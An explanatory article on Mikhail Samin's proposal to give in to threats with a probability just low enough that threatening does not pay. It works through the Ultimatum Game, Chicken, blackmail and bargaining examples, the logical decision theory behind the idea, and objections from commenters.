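# Mikhail Samin's proposal for giving in to threats without encouraging them

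## What problem is the proposal meant to solve?

An agent makes a threat when it declares that it will do something that would harm both sides unless another agent, the target, complies. It does this to change what the target does. In *Blackmail / Extortion*, Ravid and Raemon use "extortion" for threatening people to get something out of them, and "blackmail" for extortion in which the threatener would reveal information. Both count as threats here. A bank that warns it will repossess a house after missed payments is not making a threat, because repossession serves the bank's interests whether or not the warning changes anyone's behaviour.

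Threats pose a dilemma for the target. A target with a reputation for giving in attracts more threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as the strongest reputational effect on the target's side, and as a possible reason so many people feel that one should not give in. The target could instead publicly commit to always refusing. That removes the reason to threaten, but only for threateners who know about the refusal and respond to it. Some will threaten anyway, out of ignorance, miscalculation or a sincere belief that their demand is fair, and the target then suffers the full harm every time. The target also can't count on the threat being a bluff, since carrying out one threat makes the threatener's next one more credible.

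Mikhail Samin proposed a middle course between always giving in to threats and always refusing in a 2024 post, "How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)". The target should give in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better on average by being fair. In many games, the target still gives in most of the time, but nobody gains on average by threatening it.

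The proposal is a policy, a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. Its appeal depends on when one thinks agents should choose a policy and when they should choose single acts. Two small games illustrate the difference.

### The two games

In the Ultimatum Game, two players have one chance to divide $10 provided by an experimenter. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts it, both take their shares. If not, both get nothing.

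Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* uses a used-car sale to explain why such a simple set-up deserves attention. Suppose a town has only one person selling a used car, who values it at $5,000, and only one person looking to buy, who values it at $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they split the $3,000 surplus. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $300 of that surplus, the same share as $1 out of $10 in the game. Real haggling also involves counteroffers and reputations, but the core problem is the same where there is no market with competing bids.

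Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other. Each can swerve or keep going. Samin uses these payoffs, with the row driver's number first:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **Swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A driver cannot decline to take part, because refusing to play against an insistent opponent amounts to swerving, as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out. Chicken is famous for the conclusion, also drawn in that text, that the most effective "rational" strategy is to display an irrational commitment to lethal risk. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other can only choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 100 by crashing.

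In the standard version of the game, two drivers who both swerve get about as much in total as a pair in which only one swerves. In Samin's version, they get nothing if both swerve and 4 in total if exactly one does. The sensible agreement is therefore to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. Samin takes that 2 as the fair payoff, meaning what the target thinks the other side should get from a fair agreement.

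The games also differ in how much a refusal hurts the person refusing. A responder who turns down $1 is no worse off than if nobody had offered any money. A driver who refuses to yield to an opponent who has locked the steering wheel ends up much worse off than at the start. Samin treats the unfair offer and the locked wheel as the same kind of problem, an ultimatum the target must answer, but a policy of always refusing is much more harmful to the driver than to the responder.

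### Why a rational agent might take the $1

The standard analysis of both games comes from causal decision theory, in which an agent compares its possible acts by their effects and treats whatever the act cannot physically affect as fixed. If the proposer has offered $1, the responder can no longer change the offer, and accepting leaves the responder $1 richer than refusing would, so the responder accepts. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9.

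The same reasoning leads the second driver to swerve and a blackmail victim to pay. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an enemy sets up an automatic mechanism that will publish a secret, badly hurting both parties, unless the target sends 10 bitcoins. Once the mechanism is running, paying has better consequences than not paying.

Evidential decision theory, the main academic rival, has an agent choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. The theory doesn't help here because, as Yudkowsky notes, once the responder has seen a $1 offer, refusing it is no longer evidence about which offer was coming. The evidential responder therefore takes the dollar too.

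People mostly do not behave like this. In one experiment that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted an even split 96% of the time, $4 in 79% of cases, and $1 in only 20%. A proposer who offered them $1 would have earned $1.80 on average, against $4.80 for offering half. But people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the tempting answer is wrong, accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer would have earned $5.52 on average by offering them $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5. Their policy was exploitable, meaning that the proposer could gain more from an unfair offer than from a fair one. The average responders were not exploitable in this way because they refused $4 more often, but offering them $4 would have earned the proposer only six cents less than offering half.

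Another finding suggests that responders consider the proposer's choice as well as the money. People accept $2 far more readily when the rules forbid the proposer to offer more. Refusing would gain them nothing in that case, because the proposer could not have made a better offer.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories built around this kind of consideration. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines the version of that name, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The paper gives the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still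 shows 7336. A proposer who predicts the responder well has, in effect, a second calculator. If the responder's reasoning ends in "accept $1", so does the proposer's model of that reasoning, and the proposer bases the offer on that model.

The difference fits into two lines of algebra. Let π(q) be the probability with which a responder accepts an offer of q dollars.

- The causal responder takes q as given and maximises π(q) × q. For any positive offer, that means accepting for certain.
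- The logical responder maximises the sum, over all possible offers, of P(q | π) × π(q) × q, where P(q | π) is the chance that the proposer makes offer q to somebody with policy π.

The first expression leaves out the proposer's thinking. In the second, refusing a low offer loses money if the offer is made, but also makes that offer less likely. Against a proposer who predicts perfectly and wants as much as possible, a policy of accepting anything earns $1, while a policy of refusing anything under $5 earns $5.

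One might object that once the $1 offer has arrived, the policy has failed to prevent it, so the responder should accept. The answer depends on the responder being updateless, which means that it follows the policy that looked best before it observed its present situation, even when another act now looks better. Wei Dai described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post that the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009.

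The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and involves no threat. A selfish driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A causal reasoner would keep the money once in town, because paying then gains nothing, but the driver can usually tell this in the desert and leaves such people behind. Yudkowsky and Soares put the loss from being left to die at $1,000,000. If the driver errs equally often about honest and dishonest passengers, the average loss is $10,990 for travellers who will pay and $990,000 for those who will not. An updateless traveller pays even after being rescued, because paying is part of the policy that gets people rescued. An updateless responder refuses the $1 for the same reason.

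For older puzzles of this type, causal decision theorists developed the reply that some situations happen to reward irrational dispositions, and that an agent who meets one is unlucky, not mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor of this kind reacts only to what the agent would do, whatever its reasoning, and that every agent is free to take the rewarded action. They add that a causal reasoner, if warned in advance, would gladly bind itself to act as a functional reasoner acts anyway. This is a fair point about the hitchhiker, where everybody can see the good policy in advance. They acknowledge a gap in their own theory. It requires an agent to imagine the logically impossible case in which its decision function gives an output that it does not in fact give, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities. In the algebra above, the whole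 difficulty is in the term P(q | π).

### What the choice of policy leaves open

Someone who accepts LDT still doesn't know how to respond to threats. The argument for refusing $1 works just as well for refusing $8. If a causal proposer can predict what an updateless responder will do, the responder does best by rejecting everything below $9, and the proposer then does best by offering $9. When both players reason this way, each wants to hold firm and have the other give in, and Yudkowsky reports that nobody has derived the outcome from first principles.

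A related weakness is that the formula for LDT, as written, resists a simple blackmailer but gives in to a cleverer one. Arbital describes an agent that looks at how the target chooses its policy, then ruins the outcome for both of them unless the target has settled on unconditional cooperation. A target that searches its possible policies for the best one will find that every form of resistance ends in ruin, so it will surrender. Arbital lists as an open problem how to derive an equilibrium in which capable agents ignore extortion, and suggests in passing that a target might refuse just often enough to leave the extorter with no expected gain.

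The players can use fairness to coordinate. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Accepting every lower offer would encourage the proposer to offer less, but rejecting them all has a less obvious risk, because two well-meaning players would get nothing if one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. Yudkowsky suggested accepting unfair offers with some probability, and Samin's post extends this idea from splitting money to threats, ultimatums and commitments in general.

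### The post and its aim

Samin published the post on 12 September 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the work on logical decision theory first appeared. A copy appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, and it is also available as a paper. Samin runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. He earlier crowdfunded a Russian printing of a book by Yudkowsky.

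The short, informal post works through the Ultimatum Game and Chicken, then covers some complications, such as a target who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. Samin writes about LDT agents throughout, and the incentive argument works only if the threatener has some idea of how the target will respond. According to the opening summary, the strategy had made it more intuitive to many people that smart agents probably would not threaten each other or enter commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit to a demand before learning what the other has done.

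One commenter wrote that the strategy looked like a solution to a problem they mostly did not have, since few people receive clear-cut threats. Samin replied that human uses were secondary. He chiefly meant the post to imply things about AI systems and about agents in a larger universe, including aliens, which he expects to coordinate with one another and almost never to race. He thought that bargaining is common enough among people but that clear threats are rarer. The commenter had offered taxes as a possible example, since people who do not pay them can be jailed. Samin granted that taxes are somewhat like threats but doubted that they are unfair, because people want everyone to pay them so that good governments can work.

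## How is the probability of giving in calculated?

The target needs to know three payoffs to the other side: what that side gets if the target gives in, what it gets if the target refuses, and what it would have got from a fair agreement. Yudkowsky worked towards this calculation over several years, starting with a version without randomness.

### From unfair bargains to random acceptance

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. They play four rounds and can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. Cooperating throughout earns them 12 each, which Yudkowsky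 takes as the fair outcome. Without a deal, they defect throughout and get 8 each.

Suppose the other player will agree only to a plan in which it defects once while the target cooperates every time. The plan gives the target 9 and the other player 14. The target seems to have a reason to agree, since 9 is more than the 8 it would get without an agreement. But if it does, everyone who can read its code will offer it this plan and nothing better.

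Yudkowsky answered that the target may accept less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than its own. The target should turn down (9, 14) and even (11, 13), but it can accept (10, 11). The other player then gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing from its demand, and both players are still better off than at (8, 8).

This works only where an outcome like (10, 11) is available. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder offered $4 can only accept it or get nothing. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested using chance to create the missing outcome. The target could accept (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). The other side's expected payoff would then be 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly its fair payoff, and the target's would be 10.4. Somebody objected that this was still exploitable, because the other side lost nothing by asking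 for more than its fair payoff. Someone replied that the target could leave the other side with slightly less than the fair amount. In his note on the history of the idea, Samin says the commenter almost reached the rule and missed only this small reduction, though the reply in the same thread supplies it.

By 2016 random acceptance had become the main proposal. On his page about the Ultimatum Game, Yudkowsky suggested that a responder who thinks $5 is fair might accept a lower offer of q dollars with probability

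p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The proposer keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts, so without the exponent the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every offer and have no reason to prefer the fair one. An exponent slightly above 1 makes each lower offer slightly worse for the proposer. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so by Yudkowsky's rounded figures the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. By the same formula, the responder accepts an offer of $1 about 55% of the time, and the proposer expects about $4.97.

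Yudkowsky taught the rule again in "planecrash", a serial story in which children from a fictional society called dath ilan divide 12 jellychips. The fair split is 6:6. A child offered 7:5 should accept with slightly less than 6/7 probability (86%), and a child offered 8:4 should accept with a probability a little further below 6/8 (75%). The children learn to refuse only often enough to remove what the other could expect to gain from an unfair offer, and not to retaliate, because the offer might be an honest mistake.

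*Probabilistic Negotiation*, an earlier retelling of the same passage, turns it into a $10 game and describes an attempt to use it at work. Its author told a manager that the chance of staying would be 100% after the top performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed. The post doesn't derive these percentages from what a low rating would save the company, so it is unclear whether they made an unfair rating unprofitable.

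Samin kept the arithmetic, and his main addition was to apply it to any game with a fair outcome to coordinate on, including Chicken. The proposer can use the rule too. If a responder rejects everything below $6, the proposer can offer $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time and otherwise offer less. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point, that a responder who accepts only $9 should get that offer at most 55% of the time.

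### The general rule

Let the other side get G if the target gives in, D if the target refuses, and F at the fair outcome. If the target gives in with probability p, the other side expects p × G + (1 − p) × D. The demand fails to pay when this is less than F:

p × G + (1 − p) × D < F

Rearranging gives

p < (F − D) / (G − D)

The target should give in with a probability just below this limit. The denominator is how much more the other side gets if the target gives in than if it refuses, and the numerator is how much more the other side gets by being fair than by making the demand and being refused. For an unfair demand, F lies between D and G, so the limit lies between 0 and 1. The limit is high when the demand is only slightly unfair. It is also high when refusal hurts the other side badly, because a small chance of a large loss can then cancel the gain.

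| Case | G | D | F | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6, about 83% |
| Offer of $1 out of $10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5/9, about 56% |
| The (11, 13) bargain of 2013 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 4/5, or 80% |
| Chicken, other driver committed to going straight | 5 | −100 | 2 | 102/105, about 97% |

D has to include whatever the other side can still get after a refusal. Yudkowsky warned about this in 2013, using the example of a paperclip buyer. Selling the buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not penalise the buyer if the shop next door will sell the other half at the same price. If a proposer could still make $3 elsewhere after a $4 offer is refused, and the fair payoff is still $5, the limit drops from 5/6 to (5 − 3)/(6 − 3), or 2/3.

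Second offers complicate the calculation. Suppose a proposer offers $1 and, if the responder rejects it, offers $5. D is then 5, and the limit is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. An example in the discussion under Samin's post gives the same result: a responder who accepts the $1 half the time, and otherwise takes the even split, leaves the proposer with $7 on average and itself with $3. The suggested remedy was to always reject the opening offer, explain the policy, and randomise only when an offer is final. The commenter who had raised the problem was not convinced, because a seller may return with a better offer after its alternative turns out worse than expected, and a buyer who refuses to reopen talks then loses a good trade. The buyer often can't tell that seller from one who opened low as a tactic.

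### Why risk a crash?

In Chicken, Samin has the target swerve 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. The threatener then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, a little less than the 2 it would expect from an agreed coin toss. The target expects 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97.

| What the target does | Threatener expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 5 | −1 |
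| Swerves 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Never swerves | −100 | −100 |
| Agrees with the other driver on a fair coin toss | 2 | 2 |

The target loses far less on average by following the rule than by always refusing. But once the other driver has locked the steering wheel, taking a 3% chance of a crash is a loss when considered as a single act.

The risk makes sense only as part of a policy that the other driver could take into account before locking the wheel. Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about an agent called Fiona. She refuses to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the demand, with $1,000,000 at stake, because blackmailers almost never blackmail agents who refuse to pay.

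Fiona chooses either to pay or to refuse with certainty, whereas Samin's rule uses the probabilities in between. If the threatener knows p, the probability that the target gives in, and cares only about its own average payoff, it stops threatening as soon as p falls below the limit. Lowering p further does nothing more to deter it, but increases the target's expected loss whenever somebody makes the threat anyway.

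Samin's payoffs also determine how much deterrence the target needs. Suppose every opponent locks the wheel against a driver known to always swerve, so that driver gets −1 each time. A driver known to follow the 97% rule gets 2 from each opponent it deters and −3.97 from each opponent it doesn't. The rule does better than always swerving if it deters at least half of them. If no opponent can tell what the target's policy is, the rule deters nobody, and the target takes the 3% risk without any benefit.

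### Other ways to respond to a low offer

The simplest unexploitable policy in the Ultimatum Game is a flat threshold, where the responder accepts $5 or more and rejects everything else. It deters unfair offers at least as well as Samin's rule. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* argued that publishing acceptance probabilities can't induce a rational proposer to offer more than a threshold would, and may tempt an overoptimistic one to make an unfair offer. Randomising helps once an unfair offer has been made, because a threshold leaves both players with nothing, while a responder offered $4 under Samin's rule still gets $3.33 on average.

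Before reading the solution, a commenter on Samin's post thought of accepting with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. If the responder is offered a fraction x, the proposer expects x × (1 − x) of the total, which is highest when x is one half. Samin agreed that this policy is unexploitable. But a responder using it accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Samin's rule, and rejects even a fair offer half the time.

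The table compares how often a responder accepts under each policy. The last column gives the average for human responders in the experiment that Yudkowsky reports. The figures for Samin's rule are upper limits, so the responder would accept unfair offers slightly less often than shown.

| Offer | Flat threshold | Fraction offered | Samin's rule | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 96% |
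| $4 | 0% | 40% | 83% | 79% |
| $3 | 0% | 30% | 71% | 45% |
| $2 | 0% | 20% | 62.5% | 27% |
| $1 | 0% | 10% | 56% | 20% |

Samin calls his rule optimal because it accepts with the highest probability that doesn't make it exploitable. The proposer still does best by offering $5, as with the commenter's policy, but the players get their money much more often. The commenter also pointed out that the fraction rule has no obvious equivalent in other games that involve threats, such as one where a player locks their steering wheel and there is no offer to take a fraction of.

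A responder might try to use probabilities to demand more than a fair share. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. A proposer who gave in completely would then offer two-thirds of the money, but the responder would accept only four times in nine and would average $2.96, less than the $5 it would get from a fair agreement. A reply added that fixing this flaw would not help against an ideal agent, which would treat the steep schedule as an unfair demand and choose its offers so that the responder averaged less than $5.

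### How far below the limit?

If the target gives in with exactly the limiting probability, the other side expects the same payoff from the unfair demand as from the fair outcome. A commenter on the 2013 post pointed out that standard theory doesn't specify what an agent does when two options are worth the same to it, and that some agents, which the commenter called "pirates", might break ties by choosing whatever hurts the opponent most. The target should therefore give in with a slightly lower probability, so that even pirates expect less from the unfair demand than from the fair outcome.

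The margin has to be larger when the proposer can't tell what kind of responder it faces. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. Some responders might be "doves", who accept $3 offers 90% of the time and give the proposer an average of $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer who can't identify them does better by offering everyone $3. With one dove in ten, the other responders would have to accept $3 less than about 69% of the time, instead of about 71%, to make the offer unprofitable again.

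Yudkowsky suggests this could explain why people are harsher than the rule requires. In the experiment, they accepted $3 only 45% of the time. They seem to accept just often enough that the proposer gets, on average, about as much as they were offered. Being this harsh may make sense among strangers, some of whom will accept almost anything.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that turned the 2013 idea into a formal bargaining procedure, includes an example with a much bigger penalty than Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01. For every unit by which one player falls short of its fair payoff, the other must fall short by 0.1. Under Yudkowsky's exponent, a proposer who offers $4 loses only about half a cent for each dollar the responder loses. The 0.1 penalty would lower the acceptance rate for that offer from 83% to about 80%.

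Extra caution lowers a player's own payoff more in Chicken. If a driver swerves 95% of the time instead of 97%, the threatener's average payoff falls from 1.85 to −0.25, but the driver's own average falls from −3.97 to −5.95.

### Plain blackmail

The formula also applies to a blackmailer who demands money and offers nothing in return. In an illustrative example that isn't from Samin's post, the blackmailer demands $100 and would spend $20 to carry out the threat. The fair outcome is that the blackmailer gets nothing, so F is 0, G is 100 and D is −20. The limit is 20/120, or 1/6. If the target pays 15% of the time, the blackmailer loses an average of $2.

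Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that his definition of an unexploitable agent ruled out giving in to blackmail. If payoffs are averaged over a random choice, however, the definition allows the target to give in occasionally, because the blackmailer still does worse on average than if it had made no threat. When the fair gain is zero, the target can give in more than half the time only if the blackmailer would lose more by carrying out the threat than it would gain from the demand. Samin's limit in Chicken is as high as 97% because the threatener risks losing 100 to gain 3 more than its fair payoff.

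If carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer nothing, the limit is zero and the target should never pay. The blackmailer still breaks even, so guaranteed refusal gives it no positive reason to stop. But if obtaining the secret costs it $10 whether or not the target pays, threatening loses money on average as long as the target pays less than 10% of the time.

These calculations don't take into account the harm to the target. The limit is 1/6 whether publication would cost the target $1,000 or $1,000,000. At $1,000, a target who pays 15% of the time loses an average of $865 per threat received, compared with $100 for always paying.

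## When is this better than refusing every threat?

A target who gives in 15% of the time still suffers the threatened harm the other 85% of the time. Refusing every time would be simpler and hardly worse for the target, and Yudkowsky has argued for it.

### The case for refusing everything

In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky reasons that behaving like a rock takes little effort, so a rational agent should never do worse than a rock would, unless somebody will spend resources to punish its way of making decisions. He adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player presses it, both get −100. A player could announce that it will press Nuke unless the other cooperates, and then defect when the other gives in. Nobody would make this threat against a rock, because it does the same thing whatever anyone announces. An agent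 therefore benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

*Blackmail nukes and the prisoners dilemma*, an earlier post that credits the model to Yudkowsky, describes the threat as a list of replies to the other player's moves. A Baron will defect if a Countess cooperates, and will press the nuclear button if she does anything else. Adopting this list helps the Baron only if the Countess takes it into account when she chooses her move.

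The definition in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* also rules out paying with certainty, because that would leave the victim worse off and the blackmailer better off than if the blackmailer had stayed away.

Arbital says a rational agent might want a reputation for "not giving in to blackmail" and for refusing a $4 offer 17% of the time. On this view, the target always refuses blackmail but randomises its response to unfair divisions, whereas under Samin's proposal it randomises in both cases.

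The 2025 post also raises an objection to the comparison with a rock. A threatener with many victims might occasionally nuke a rock to show the others that turning into one won't save them. Being a rock is then no longer safe, because the threatener gains from carrying out the threat even though the rock never responds.

### How much more must refusal deter?

If every possible threatener knows the target's policy and responds to it, nobody makes a threat, and Samin's proposal gives the same result as refusing every threat. The results differ only when someone makes a demand anyway, because of an honest disagreement about fairness, a mistake, or an inability to respond to the target's policy.

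In Samin's Chicken example, a driver who reaches a fair agreement expects a payoff of 2. Against an opponent who locks the steering wheel regardless, a driver following the 97% rule expects −3.97, and one who never swerves gets −100. Compared with a fair agreement, the driver following the rule loses about 6 and the one who never swerves loses 102. Never swerving is therefore the better policy only if it reduces the number of such opponents by a factor of more than 17.

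Samin's rule might still encourage threats, because an opponent only has to slightly overestimate how often the target swerves. An opponent who knows that the target swerves 97% of the time expects 1.85 from locking the wheel, slightly less than the fair payoff of 2. An opponent who believes the figure is 98% expects 2.90 and goes ahead. To make the same mistake about a driver who never swerves, an opponent would have to believe that the driver almost always does.

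Randomising has almost no advantage against plain blackmail. With the earlier figures, a target facing $1,000 of harm loses an average of $865 per threat by paying 15% of the time and $1,000 by always refusing. Always refusing is better if it prevents at least 14% of the threats that would otherwise arrive. Randomising helps most where the target can give in often without making the demand profitable, as in Chicken or with slightly unfair offers.

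### Two honest players who disagree

Suppose a proposer sincerely thinks that 6:4 is a fair division of $10, and the responder thinks 5:5 is. The proposer offers $4. A responder who refuses every unfair offer leaves them both with nothing. Under Samin's rule, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. On average, the proposer gets about $5, the responder gets about $3.33, and about one sixth of the money is lost.

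The loss grows with the disagreement, from 2/7 of the money for a 7:3 offer to 3/8 for 8:2 and 4/9 for 9:1. Even at 9:1, the players keep more than half of what they could have had.

The players could lose less if they bargained before anyone made an offer. One commenter on the 2013 post suggested giving each player what the other thinks that player deserves. The proposer would get $5 and the responder $4, so only $1 would be lost. The players could get these amounts on average by agreeing on a split of about $5.56 to $4.44 and carrying it out nine times in ten.

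Each player's payoff then depends only on the other's idea of fairness, which is a problem because a player could adopt a harsher idea, or threaten to, without lowering its own payoff. Another commenter wanted to give the lost money to a third player so that none was wasted, but admitted that this fails when everyone is part of the deal.

Some loss may be necessary to keep players honest. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste while giving the players no incentive to lie about what they want. In response, Yudkowsky proposed random acceptance, aiming to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

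### Where does the fair point come from?

Samin's rule takes the fair payoff as given. Yudkowsky did the same in 2013, when he asked readers to assume a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. He pointed out that there is no standard way to split utilities evenly, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change what that player would choose.

Samin mentions two formal candidates, the Shapley value and the ROSE value, and adds that people might use their intuitions. A player's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In Yudkowsky's car example, neither the buyer nor the seller can create any surplus alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole $3,000. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets $1,500, and the fair price is $6,500.

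ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It also averages over orders, but the player who goes first pays the second only as much as the second could have secured without a deal. The second player keeps any further gain from cooperating. ROSE appeals to a target worried about threats because players' ROSE values stay the same if each of them receives a button that destroys some of the others' payoffs. But a player can still gain from a threat by arranging to spoil only the other player's options that don't favour the threatener.

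The Shapley and ROSE values can give very different fair prices. Suppose a baker has a loaf that will otherwise be thrown away, and a customer values it at $3. The fair price is $1.50 under the Shapley value but about a cent under the ROSE value, because the baker has no better use for the loaf. One reader of the ROSE proposal asked how an honest baker could make a profit on those terms. The reader suggested that the baker phone the customer before baking, when a customer who wanted bread would agree to cover the cost of the ingredients.

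If the baker thinks the Shapley value gives the fair split and the customer thinks the ROSE value does, both can be sincere. Under Samin's rule, the baker would still refuse the customer's offer of one cent about half the time and throw the bread away.

### Should anyone revise their idea of fairness?

In the dath ilan story, the children play repeatedly and refuse fewer offers as they come to agree on what is fair. A commenter on Samin's post doubted that adults could rely on this. A player that updates its idea of fairness whenever others reject its offers may become exploitable again. If nobody updates, the rule wastes little in the Ultimatum Game, but in real-world bargains, which are far more complex, it could be almost as bad as never giving in.

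Samin replied that updating makes sense for children playing with other children, partly because they are learning how much effort various tasks take for different people. An adult bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't update, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric.

This addresses the worry about exploitation but not the worry about waste. Suppose a joint project needs five separate agreements, each with a 5/6 chance of success, and one failure sinks the project. The project then goes ahead only about 40% of the time, or about 16% if it needs ten agreements. The players could avoid most of this loss by bargaining over the whole project at once, if they can foresee all its parts.

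Commenters on the 2013 post discussed whether agents can safely revise their ideas of fairness. One thought that anyone who adjusts to other people's definitions is trivially exploitable. Another replied that others can't exploit an agent that revises its definition only in its own favour. But Yudkowsky noted that a player who adopts a more self-favouring idea of fairness does worse against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed, and if two agents both do this, their ideas of fairness will move further apart.

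### Stones and boulders

Applying either policy requires deciding what counts as a threat. *Credible commitments*, a text on strategy, defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and notes that a failed threat also harms the player who made it. That harm gives the threatener a reason to stop if the target won't comply.

Some opponents seem unable to stop making threats. Samin imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs the target knows. He advises treating it like any other threatener. A target that ignores the opponent's inner workings and responds only to the demand will have far fewer such players sent against it.

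*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a similar opponent against logical decision theory. Two players each name a dollar amount. If the total is at most $10, each gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing. A rock with $9 painted on it gets $9 from an agent that sees the number and asks for $1. If the agent follows Samin's rule, it asks for $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and asks for more the rest of the time. The rock then averages a little under $5, and the agent averages about 56 cents.

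A commenter on Samin's post objected that this advice fails outside such games. Drivers swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards them or an animal that can't model their reasoning. If targets give in to nature, agents have an incentive to look like part of nature or to avoid modelling other agents.

Samin answered that the cause of the boulder matters. If the target's way of making decisions doesn't affect how many boulders come, the target should swerve. If somebody became a boulder, or sent one, because they expected agents to swerve, the boulder is a threat, even if they never thought about this target in particular. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between a robot designed to reject everything below $9 and a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A proposer should offer the robot $9 at most 55% of the time, but everyone should accept the grain.

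This also covers people who act for others. Another commenter pointed out that companies staff their customer service lines with people who have no authority to offer better terms. The company that wrote the employee's instructions can respond to the customer's policy, even though the employee can't.

The reply is convincing when the target can tell where the boulder came from. Otherwise, the target has to treat natural boulders and disguised agents alike. With Samin's Chicken payoffs, taking a 3% risk of a crash lowers the target's expected payoff by about 3 each time the boulder is natural, and raises it by 3 each time the risk deters a disguised agent. The risk is worthwhile only if the agents it would deter are at least about as common as real boulders. On most roads they are rarer, so the commenter has a point. An agent that could pass for a boulder would benefit from doing so, as long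 as few others did.

### Mortgages, rent and bandits

Samin treats rent like the bank's warning about missed mortgage payments. That warning isn't a threat, because repossession serves the bank anyway. Similarly, a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay because the landlord can then rent the home to someone who will, and so the tenant should pay. Samin adds the condition that nobody deliberately turned themselves into an agent with these preferences to extract the money.

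Bandits who demand half the farmers' wheat are harder to classify. If they would gain by killing the farmers and taking everything, their demand isn't a threat in this sense, and the farmers should hand over the wheat. If the bandits would lose more by fighting than the wheat is worth to them, it is a threat. Bluffing bandits therefore have a reason to look eager for a fight, as a commenter pointed out in a separate discussion of Yudkowsky's views. The farmers have to judge whether to believe them, which is much more complicated than never giving in.

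The compliance formula makes this problem worse. Only the bandits know what they would gain or lose by fighting, and a small change in that figure can move the farmers from almost always refusing to paying. Suppose the bandits demand 50 sacks and would lose 5 by fighting, and the fair outcome is no raid. The farmers should then pay less than one time in eleven. The less the bandits would lose, the less often the farmers should pay. But if the bandits would gain 5 sacks by fighting, refusal no longer deters them, and the farmers should pay to avoid a fight.

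Samin thinks it makes sense to jail people to keep them from committing more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that the state has an interest in punishing anyway, because other people are watching. If so, a smart offender can't safely ignore the threat of punishment, for the same reason that a victim who refuses every threat isn't safe from a threatener with many victims.

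### What if the target doesn't know the payoffs?

Samin advises refusing if the target knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. If the target knows something about them, it can give in with a probability low enough to be certain not to encourage the threat.

The certainty can lead to large losses. This illustrative calculation keeps the target's payoffs from Samin's version of Chicken, but the other driver loses less than 100 in a crash.

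| Cost of a crash to the other driver | What that driver expects if the target swerves 97% of the time | Limit on the target's chance of swerving | What the target expects near that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 | 97% | −3.97 |
| 50 | 3.35 | about 94.5% | −6.4 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 80% | −20.8 |
| 0 | 4.85 | 40% | −60.4 |

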